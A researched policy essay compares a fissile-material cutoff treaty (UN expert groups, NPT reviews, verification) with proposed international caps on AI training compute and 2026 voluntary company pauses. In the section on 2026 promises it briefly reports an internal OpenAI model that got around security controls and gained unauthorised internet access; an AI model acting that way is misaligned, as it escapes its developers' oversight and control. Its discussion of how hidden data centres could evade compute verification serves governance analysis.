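A treaty would be worth more or less depending on who joined:

- **Britain and France, with states that have no nuclear weapons.** Their two halts would become legally binding and, under the French draft, open to inspection.
- **Russia and the United States as well.** Neither could legally resume production for weapons, though both would keep their large stocks.
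- **China as well.** It would have to give up the option of making more weapons material, and India would lose one of its reasons for refusing to stop.
- **India and Pakistan as well.** They would have to end their current production for weapons, which adds roughly enough material for 30 warheads a year.

The last figure uses the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of their stocks and leaves out India's reactor-grade plutonium.

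If only the five NPT nuclear-weapon states joined, the treaty might not stop any current weapons production, because all five appear to have stopped already. But it would prevent them from resuming production and let inspectors check compliance, a substantial gain over the present declarations. China's membership would matter most, because it is the most likely of the five to need more material.

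Countries that stayed out of a cutoff treaty might also join later. France and China took no part in negotiating the NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, but both joined in 1992. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined, even though nearly every other country has. A cutoff treaty could start without Pakistan and let it join later, but the NPT's history gives little reason to expect that wide membership alone would persuade Pakistan to stop producing fissile material.

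## What expert groups and review meetings have achieved without negotiations

With the Conference on Disarmament deadlocked, governments have worked on a cutoff treaty in other ways. Two UN expert groups set out what the treaty could contain. They turned broad disputes into specific options but could not make governments choose among them. NPT members agreed in 2000 and 2010 to seek negotiations, but failed to agree on any new text in 2026.

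### The expert group of 2014–2015

In 2012 the UN General Assembly asked for a group of experts to make recommendations that could "contribute to but not negotiate" a treaty based on the Shannon mandate. The group met in Geneva for eight weeks in 2014 and 2015, chaired by Elissa Golberg of Canada. Its report is the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015).

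The group's experts came from 25 states, including India and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Only the Czech Republic, Finland and Kazakhstan sent someone from outside the diplomatic service or foreign ministry. China's expert was Shen Jian, now its ambassador for disarmament.

The group worked by consensus and adopted its report unanimously. To reach consensus, the experts recorded disagreements by writing that "most", "many", "some" or "few" of them held a view, without naming countries. This makes it hard to tell from the report what states would accept. "A few experts" might mean those from China and Russia, whose membership in a treaty matters a great deal, or those from two states that have never made fissile material.

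The experts agreed that a treaty should ban production for weapons, allow it for civilian and naval use, and require parties to declare their production plants. They also agreed that a state that withdrew should still answer for earlier violations. Most wanted to exclude tritium and allow challenge inspections. A few thought the declared halts and wide membership of the NPT had already brought many of the benefits people once expected from a cutoff. Others replied that this was true only of the benefits for preventing the spread of weapons.

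### How the experts turned disputes into options

The experts considered four definitions of fissile material:

| Definition | What it would cover | Support | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IAEA statute's "special fissionable material" | Plutonium-239, U-233 and all enriched uranium | Some | Expensive to verify, and includes material that cannot be used directly in weapons |
| The IAEA's "unirradiated direct use material" | Separated plutonium with less than 80% plutonium-238; uranium with at least 20% U-235 or U-233 | Some | Too broad for some experts, too narrow for others |
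| Weapon-grade material | Uranium with at least 90% U-235 or U-233; plutonium with more than 95% plutonium-239 | A few | A state could make usable material just below the limit |
| A mix of isotopes that negotiators would choose | Material close to what weapons contain | A few | Imprecise, and might miss usable material |

The American and French drafts use the second definition. Podvig advised the group on technical questions and ten years later proposed a treaty limited to weapon-grade material.

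The 95% limit for plutonium shows why critics worried about a narrow definition. Plutonium from Savannah River usually contained about 6% plutonium-240, so at most about 94% of it was plutonium-239. The United States could have kept making its standard weapons material without producing anything the treaty defined as fissile.

On stocks, the experts divided existing material into four categories, which let them disagree about each one separately:

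- **Made for weapons.** Some experts wanted a treaty to cover all or part of this, except what was inside the weapons themselves.
- **Surplus to weapons needs.** Many thought that once a state had declared material surplus, it should not be able to take it back.
- **Naval and other permitted military uses.** Some wanted states to declare this material and prove they had not diverted it.
- **Civilian.** Many wanted inspectors to check it.

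Some experts suggested leaving reductions in stocks to parallel agreements or additional protocols, possibly with a deadline. Pakistan's 2015 paper divided stocks into similar categories, so negotiators could look for a compromise on each category. But some experts rejected the whole exercise because they believed the mandate excluded past production.

On verification, the experts compared checking only the key plants with covering most of the fuel cycle. Some suggested a hybrid that would focus on the parts of the fuel cycle most attractive to a cheating state.

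### The preparatory group of 2017–2018

UNIDIR continued the technical discussion with a series of meetings in 2016. At the first, participants examined the structure of a treaty and a possible ban on producing any weapon-usable material (Mian, Podvig and Schaper, *FM(C)T*, 2016).

In December 2016 the General Assembly set up a second group, the High-level Expert Preparatory Group. It was to recommend "substantial elements" of a treaty, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2017), and to examine the first group's report. This mandate was closer to drafting than the first group's, but it did not include negotiating the treaty.

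The second group also had 25 members, 18 of them from the same states as before. The group again included India and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states but not Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Another Canadian, Heidi Hulan, chaired two sessions of two weeks each. She also held informal meetings open to all UN members, and Pakistan made a statement at one in New York in March 2017, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2018* (2018).

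The group adopted its report unanimously on 8 June 2018. One option in the report was an umbrella treaty that could take effect first, with two or more protocols to follow, perhaps on a fixed timetable. This built on the first group's idea of separate protocols. It might help with stocks, because states could start with a production ban and commit to a date for the rest. Pakistan would still have to trust that the later talks would succeed.

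Hulan thought the preparation was finished, and told Sanders-Zakre (2018), in *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty*, that someone had aptly described the report as "two inches from a negotiating text". But Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, found a "menu" much like the one from 2015, with no fewer options. He blamed both the unresolved differences between states and the closed meetings, which gave members no incentive to compromise.

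Meyer's assessment is more convincing, because a text that leaves verification questions open is not close to completion. The group itself concluded that the verification models needed more work to show how they would operate in practice, and that their costs needed study.

Meyer's point about incentives also explains why a third group might do no better. In a negotiation, a government might accept stricter inspections in exchange for a concession on stocks. An expert group cannot make that bargain binding, so a member who gives something up may get nothing in return.

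### Japan's Friends group

The Friends of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, a group Japan launched in September 2024, is more political. Its members want to keep governments interested in a treaty and win support for immediate negotiations. According to the United Nations, the twelve members are Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States.

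The group's first ministerial meeting, held in New York on 24 September 2025, lasted about 43 minutes. In his opening remarks, the Japanese foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, criticised "a certain country", presumably China, for building up its nuclear forces quickly and opaquely. There has been little public sign of the group's work in 2026.

Three of the four states with declared halts belong to the group, but Russia, China and the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT do not. The United States is a member, but less than two months after the ministerial meeting it abstained when a UN committee voted to keep the treaty on the General Assembly's agenda.

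### What NPT members promised

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and adopt their final documents by consensus. In 2000 they urged the Conference on Disarmament to begin cutoff negotiations immediately and aim to finish within five years. The Conference missed that target. For much of that period, China and the United States were blocking each other's proposals in Geneva, although both had agreed to the 2000 document. Pakistan did not cause the delay.

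At the 2010 review, members agreed on an action plan with several commitments on fissile material:

- **Action 15.** The Conference should begin negotiations immediately, as part of an agreed and balanced programme of work.
- **Action 16.** Nuclear-weapon states should declare material they no longer need for military purposes to the IAEA and open it to international verification.
- **Action 18.** States that had not yet done so should begin dismantling their weapons-material plants or converting them to peaceful use.

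The members dropped the five-year target for finishing a treaty and set no new one. Actions 16 and 18 were more practical, because a government could carry them out without waiting for the Conference. But the members only "encouraged" those steps, and none of the three actions involves declaring a production halt.

Britain and the other sponsors of the 2025 paper to the NPT Preparatory Committee wanted the 2026 review conference to reaffirm the Shannon mandate, acknowledge both expert groups and repeat action 18. They also wanted the Conference on Disarmament to create a body to start negotiations. They had called for new halts, but their proposed text for the review conference would only "underline the value of upholding" halts. That wording included no new request to China, whose agreement they would need.

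The 2026 NPT review conference ended on 22 May without a vote or a decision on its eight-page final draft. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, withheld the draft because he saw no prospect of consensus, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). He said more than one section had caused difficulties, but that a very important reason for the impasse was a sentence ruling out nuclear weapons for Iran. The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

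Viet's explanation does not suggest that fissile material caused the failure, but any progress on the issue was lost with the rest of the draft. Reviews in 2015 and 2022 had also ended without agreement, so the 2010 action plan is still the latest substantive text. Khotcholava (November 2026) reported continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

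Supporters can still get similar language through the General Assembly, which doesn't need consensus. In a 2025 resolution, Japan asked the five nuclear-weapon states to declare or maintain halts, and the Assembly adopted it by 147 votes to 5, with 26 abstentions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). These resolutions are not binding, and Japan did not ask India, Pakistan or Israel for halts.

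### A new group on verification

In 2025 the General Assembly voted 170 to 2, with 2 abstentions, to create a Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification. The United States and Russia voted against. The UN Secretary-General will choose 21 experts, who will serve as individuals and meet for a total of eight weeks between January 2027 and September 2029. If they can't reach consensus, each may add a separate view to the report. That should make disagreements easier to understand than in the 2015 report, which attributed views only to "some" or "few" unnamed experts.

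The new group's subject is disarmament, but some of its work could help with a cutoff:

- Methods for confirming that a state has eliminated or converted its weapons plants could also show that a production plant stays closed.
- Ways to convert secret forms of nuclear material and place it under safeguards could help inspectors check surplus material.
- Techniques for checking a state's full declaration of its material could support a treaty that covered stocks.

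The last of these would need adapting, because the resolution refers to declarations by a state that no longer has nuclear weapons. The suggested work programme also omits the routine checks at working reprocessing plants that a cutoff would need.

Only two states voted against, but they were Russia and the United States, which hold most of the world's weapons material and have the most experience of monitoring each other's. Their experts could still serve, since members won't represent governments, but the group will have trouble testing its ideas at real weapons sites if neither government cooperates.

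Eight weeks of meetings is also very little time for the task. Participants at a 2018 conference expected multilateral disarmament verification to take decades to develop, according to Wilton Park's *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018). The General Assembly can consider extending the group after it reports in 2029.

### Preparation or a substitute for negotiation?

Supporters say this work keeps drafts and expertise ready for when negotiations start. A good precedent is the group of scientific experts that met from 1976 to 1996, before and during the negotiation of the nuclear test ban treaty. VERTIC (2019), a verification organisation, used that group as its model when it consulted governments about an expert group on disarmament. But experts may have to wait a long time, as the test ban negotiations began only in the 1990s.

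Critics say the meetings substitute for negotiations and let governments appear active. The expert groups can't have caused the deadlock, which had already lasted 17 years when the General Assembly asked for the first group. They could have prolonged it if governments that were ready to negotiate elsewhere decided to wait for the experts. Internal government papers from 2012 and 2016 would be the best evidence of that.

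The public evidence on what the expert groups have achieved is mixed. In 2024 Canada, Germany and the Netherlands, the usual sponsors of the General Assembly's cutoff resolution, decided not to propose one. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, they were frustrated by the lack of progress and suggested that states might negotiate outside the Conference. Canada, which had chaired both expert groups, was evidently not satisfied with discussion alone. But the three governments have not started negotiations elsewhere.

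A better test for future meetings is whether participants drop options or change their governments' positions. If a group discards two of the four definitions of fissile material, or China agrees to a particular method of inspection, later negotiators will have less to settle. By that standard, the first group achieved a good deal by making the choices clear, and the second added much less. The think tank BASIC had hoped for more from the first group. Its *Unjamming the FM(C)T* (2013) suggested that the group might build wider support for a treaty and get the Conference moving.

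Another general review of treaty options would probably repeat most of the first two. Technical work on verification is more promising because some problems remain unsolved, and experts can make progress on them without first settling what to do about existing stocks.

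## How far AI compute resembles fissile material

Some researchers want governments to limit AI by capping compute, the processing capacity or total number of calculations used to train or run an AI system. AI chips, like fissile material, are physical and costly, and few suppliers can make them. But a chip is more like a centrifuge than the uranium inside it. If chip production stopped, existing chips could still train new AI models, and better algorithms would let them do more each year.

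### The proposed limits

Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips, which adjust billions of numbers in the model called weights. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100 chip, a common yardstick, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

The strictest of the detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. It is a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, and it aims to prevent AI much smarter than humans at all mental tasks until developers can build it safely. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, revised in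 2025), has a similar aim but would allow much larger training runs. The table adds two other plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and the "Pause Button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The thresholds come from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals.

| Plan | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on speed or chip clusters |
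|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for further training of a finished model | 10²² FLOP | More than 16 H100s only in monitored facilities |
| Pause Button | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s; licence above 10¹⁸ |

The highest threshold proposed for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Two freely available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would rule out models of that size. *Taking control* (2023), an earlier plan that Miotti co-wrote, also recommended 10²⁴. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), other authors proposed reserving training above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory. Scher and colleagues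 chose a low limit because, they acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would make an AI system dangerous.

A government could cap chip production, the computing capacity installed in one place or held in total, or the size of a single training run. These caps correspond to limits on producing, holding and using fissile material. Only two of the eight proposals, the Pause Button and the draft by Scher and colleagues, would cap chip production. The 16-chip rule limits what an owner can install without inspectors, and Aguirre's speed limit applies to running one AI system. None of the thresholds in the table limits how many chips a country may hold in total.

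Sixteen H100s working at half their top speed would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to discourage a banned run on unmonitored chips. But in about five months they could exceed the lower limit that applies to further training of a finished model.

Some American proposals from 2026 rely more on how companies use compute. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends rules on how companies divide their compute, and the government would adjust those rules as AI capabilities rose. Another option is to cap the capability of the AI systems that companies use to automate research. AI Futures Project's plans often limit research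 to less than 20% of compute, according to ptd's 2026 forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose that companies move resources away from the riskiest research once automated research passes a danger threshold. Companies would keep using their chips, and only some uses would be restricted.

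### The case for the comparison

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large AI projects need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Owners can keep others from using a chip, whereas data and software are easy to copy. Regulators can also count chips and calculations. Finally, a few companies dominate key steps in chip production.

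The supply of chips may be easier to control than that of nuclear technology. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model with enriching uranium. Factories first have to turn raw materials into chips, much as mills have to process uranium ore. But Sastry and colleagues note that chips do the processing rather than being the material processed, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

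Because of this difference, halting chip production would be more like halting centrifuge construction than halting uranium enrichment. A country that stopped making highly enriched uranium would add no more to its stock, but one that stopped making chips could keep training models on the chips it had. Trained models are the counterpart of enriched uranium, and they are much easier to spread. Once a model's weights are public, someone with moderate expertise can copy it and run it with far less compute than its training required, whereas someone with a published warhead design would still need fissile material to build the warhead.

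In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether governments could verify limits on AI by learning from nuclear inspections. In both fields, inspectors deal with companies as well as governments, with equipment that has lawful uses, and with secrets that owners want to protect. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Researchers would need to develop secure ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

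Baker examined treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US–Russian limits on weapons, and test bans. The strongest inspection systems had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors missed secret nuclear plants. But none of these treaties required nuclear-armed states to open their working fissile material plants to inspectors. Such inspections would be the closest precedent for inspecting American and Chinese data centres, and the cutoff treaty that might have required them does not exist.

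Haydn Belfield would borrow more directly from nuclear institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency and an agreement that would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The restrictions would fall mostly on countries that could not make their own chips, so those countries might object much as Pakistan objects to the rules on nuclear trade.

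### Stocks, civilian uses and lifetimes

The world produces little fissile material each year compared with what it already has. Pakistan adds about a quarter of a tonne a year to a world total of 1,810 tonnes. New production matters more for AI chips, and critics of searching for existing chips argue that new ones will soon dwarf that stock. A halt in chip production could therefore constrain AI companies sooner than a halt in fissile material production constrained Russia or the United States, which already had enough plutonium for thousands more warheads.

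Scher and colleagues would still search for the older chips. They argue that the danger depends on how many chips are outside monitoring, not on their share of the total. This is similar to the argument for including stocks in a cutoff treaty.

Civilian use is harder to separate from prohibited use with AI chips than with uranium. Inspectors can confirm by measurement that uranium is reactor fuel, which its owner would have to enrich further for a weapon. The same chips can run a customer service program one day and train a banned model the next, so inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

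Chips also have much shorter useful lives than plutonium, whose main weapons isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips could face roughly ten times the cost. But chips become outdated mainly because better ones are released, so existing chips would keep their value longer if every country stopped making them.

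A long halt on making AI chips would shrink the world's supply of compute, because existing chips would eventually break down and their owners could not replace them. The nuclear halts, by contrast, leave existing plutonium usable.

### Measuring what matters

The IAEA can use 8 kg of plutonium as a fixed measure because the amount a weapon needs depends largely on physics. A count of training operations measures danger less directly, since a better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

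Regulators would also have to decide which operations to count. When a developer modifies an existing model, *Keep the Future Human* includes the original training in the new model's total. If a small model learns from a larger model's output, its total includes the larger model's training. Discarded trial models do not count. These rules close some obvious loopholes, but inspectors would need to know a model's history, much as inspectors under a cutoff treaty would need to know when plutonium was made.

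### How better algorithms would weaken a production halt

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. If chip production stopped but this trend continued, the existing chips could do the work of three times as many after one year, nine times as many after two, and 27 times as many after three. With a sixfold improvement each year, they could do the work of 216 times as many after three years.

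| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain after one year | Gain after three years | Gain after five years | Chips needed after three years to match 10,000 today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2 | 8 | 32 | 1,250 |
| Threefold | 3 | 27 | 243 | 370 |
| Sixfold | 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 46 |

*These calculations assume that the number and speed of the chips stay the same.*

The threefold rate is an average, and progress has been uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations required by an estimated factor of 7.2. CNAS estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability fell about 1,000-fold over five years, or about fourfold a year. That figure includes gains from cheaper and faster hardware, so the part due to algorithms must be smaller.

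The sixfold rate is an assumption about faster progress and is more uncertain. AI systems might speed up the search for better algorithms, though Fist and colleagues say it is unclear how much automated research would accelerate AI capabilities. The rate of progress could also fall below threefold, because researchers need chips to test their ideas and a halt would limit their supply.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better software could raise the effective amount of compute about a trillionfold, which would take 25 years at threefold a year. The estimate is speculative because it relies partly on comparing AI training with human learning. The paper puts a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations, the same as the limit in the strictest proposed ban. If software became as efficient as the brain, even that ban might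 allow a very capable system.

A halt on chip production alone would therefore slow AI without capping it. It would end the growth that comes from adding more and faster chips, which could be a substantial benefit, but software would continue to improve. The nuclear halts limit the size of arsenals more firmly, because a state that now uses 4 kg of plutonium in each warhead would have to cut that to about 150 g to make 27 times as many from the same stock.

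A fixed limit on training runs has the same weakness. To keep capabilities at what 10²⁴ operations can produce today, regulators would have to lower the limit to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years of threefold annual progress. At the sixfold rate, they would have to lower it to 4.6 × 10²¹, below the point at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms too. They accept that this is normally a bad idea, but fear that ordinary computers would otherwise become powerful enough to be dangerous. They think inspectors could use interviews and whistleblowers because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Neither draft cutoff treaty restricts research, so their proposal would be far more intrusive.

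### What inspectors could verify

A halt on making advanced chips would probably be easier to verify than a halt on enriching uranium. Koopmanschap and Barten think no one could secretly build a factory for the most advanced AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex. Centrifuge plants are much easier to hide. Inspectors could track new chips from the few existing factories to the data centres that use them.

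Known data centres are harder to check without shutting them down. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results matched. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, including meters inside chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules.

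Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, mainly because inspectors could cut the power if they had doubts. A shutdown would stop a violation, but also any permitted work on the same chips. Governments might hesitate to accept a system that depended on shutdowns.

Hidden data centres are the most serious problem, just as undeclared plants would be under a cutoff treaty. Inspectors have no equivalent of the uranium particles that can reveal enrichment, and chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings that house just 15% of the total, but it looked only for large sites. Many of the rest could probably be traced, which might leave about a million unaccounted for.

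Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a computer program recognised every data centre in the sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100s. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. The table shows how quickly facilities of different sizes could exceed the proposed limits.

| Facility size, in H100s | How visible it is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
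|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 234 days | 6.4 years | 641 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of ordinary commercial buildings | 23 days | 234 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it | 2.3 days | 23 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 6 hours | 2.3 days | 234 days |

*Times assume that the chips run at half their top speed. Visibility follows Koopmanschap and Barten.*

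A stricter limit is therefore harder to verify. A single container of chips, which inspectors could miss, would take less than eight months to break a ban at 10²⁴ operations. A ban at 10²⁷ would be much easier to check at first, but if algorithms improved 27-fold, a run of 3.7 × 10²⁵ operations would produce the capability that had required 10²⁷. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could complete that run in about three months.

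Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than these estimates suggest, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility with as many as 100,000 H100s. They also do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which could be harder than the technical work. The Institute for Progress recommends that the two governments use their dialogue on AI to prepare verification measures. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the executive who had proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI models conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

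## What a compute cap would be worth if it were only declared

A compute cap that companies or governments only declared would probably last as long as it was easy to keep. That may not be long, because AI developers still want more compute. During 2026, leading American companies voluntarily slowed some of their work, though doing so put them at some disadvantage. But none of these steps limited how much compute a company could own, and outsiders could check only some of them. China and other latecomers would also have reason to reject a cap that kept them behind.

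### Three views of a declared cap

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to improve AI capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that because laws take time, companies should agree on voluntary standards in the meantime. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he described Anthropic's own measures as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

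Amodei isn't asking for a compute cap here, and he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Applying his argument to caps is an inference. The nuclear halts give it some support, since they have lasted for decades while the treaty has stalled. The United States and France also later drafted treaties that would have made their own pledges binding, so an early declaration need not prevent a later law.

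A more sceptical view is that a declared cap binds only those who give up nothing by accepting it. Pakistan says this about the cutoff treaty, and applying it to compute is again an inference. A company could announce a limit above anything it planned to use, take the credit, and drop the limit once it began to matter. The newsletter writer thezvi comes close to this view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he agrees with Amodei that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

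Others want verification to come with the cap. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of chips as well as limits on training. Amodei partly shares this view. He wants companies to give embedded evaluators, who are outside experts, access like that of employees, and calls this the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down.

The best argument for verification is that it would help companies that want to keep their promises. OpenAI stopped some training in September without knowing whether its rivals had comparable safety standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company in that position has a reason to resume training even if it would rather no one did.

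### What companies and governments promised in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI paused some training in August and restarted it later that month. The company stopped this training again in September after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

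The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by employees of AI companies, asked the US government to prepare for slower development but committed no company to anything. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, and Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

Anthropic has done the most since October. Six researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, have had employee-like access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Anthropic then postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to at least January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can help improve later models. Amodei calls these voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to the newsletter post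 *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The United States and China have promised each other much less. In September they agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to share methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

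President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but does not explain what they are. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither report mentions a limit on compute.

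| Step | Promise | Who could check | What ended it or could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier pledge | Pause development if safeguards were inadequate | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic dropped it in February |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stop training and evaluating its most capable models | Mainly OpenAI | OpenAI's own decision |
| White House accord | Voluntary safety measures | Evaluators whom the companies admit | A company's decision to leave |
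| Anthropic's training delay | No pretraining of the next model until at least January | METR's researchers, in part | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days before a new model helps improve later ones | METR's researchers, in part | Anthropic's own decision |
| US–China dialogue | Exchange views and report incidents | No agreed inspector | Either government's decision |

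*The last two columns are partly inferences from the published terms.*

### Did the promises cost anything?

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial. He said the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, a six-week delay now would lose as much progress as a 12-week delay would have a year ago. Anthropic also moved capability researchers to safety work and paused the general release of new frontier models.

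This is reasonable evidence that companies sometimes make promises that require a sacrifice, but the sacrifice here was limited. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, so investors probably did not see it as a serious setback, although shares can rise for many reasons.

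The waiting period may also make little difference. Suppose a company trains a new frontier model every 120 days and can't begin improving the next one until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, would lengthen it by 50 to 75%. Both effects would be smaller in practice, because researchers could keep working with older models.

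Anthropic's waiting period also has an exemption much like the one for naval fuel. A new model may work on safety and security during the 14 days, so an inspector has to know what the work is for as well as whether the model is running. Some safety research also serves other purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

Anthropic can still buy chips during both the wait and the training delay. It can use the chips it has for customers, safety research or other work, then start the delayed training in January with more chips. In this respect, the 2026 steps are more like a promise not to run a plant for a while than a limit on the plant's size.

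### What outsiders could check

METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed shows that embedded evaluators can learn things a company's rivals would want to know. METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff, which is far better access than the visitors to Marcoule had, but Anthropic had invited them. According to thezvi, AI companies have also given evaluators less than the full access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

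OpenAI's latest proposal would be harder to check. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far AI capabilities exceed those of people. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom notes that outsiders can't confirm OpenAI's scores because the company calculates them with private code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

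A cap on compute would have an advantage over a cap on capability because inspectors can count compute, although better algorithms would gradually weaken the compute cap.

### The main difference from the nuclear halts

The four nuclear states stopped producing fissile material when they wanted no more of it for weapons. AI developers want more compute, and investors are paying for it. Elon Musk's xAI raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), while Anthropic was delaying its next one.

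The nuclear halts have lasted thirty years, but that is only weak evidence that a compute cap would last. Britain could keep its halt because its plutonium remained usable and its arsenal was small. A company that kept to a cap could fall behind its competitors within months, and its chips would wear out.

China's nuclear programme may be a closer comparison, because China apparently paused production without promising not to resume and is now expanding its arsenal. AI developers are also expanding and have reason to avoid a promise they might soon regret.

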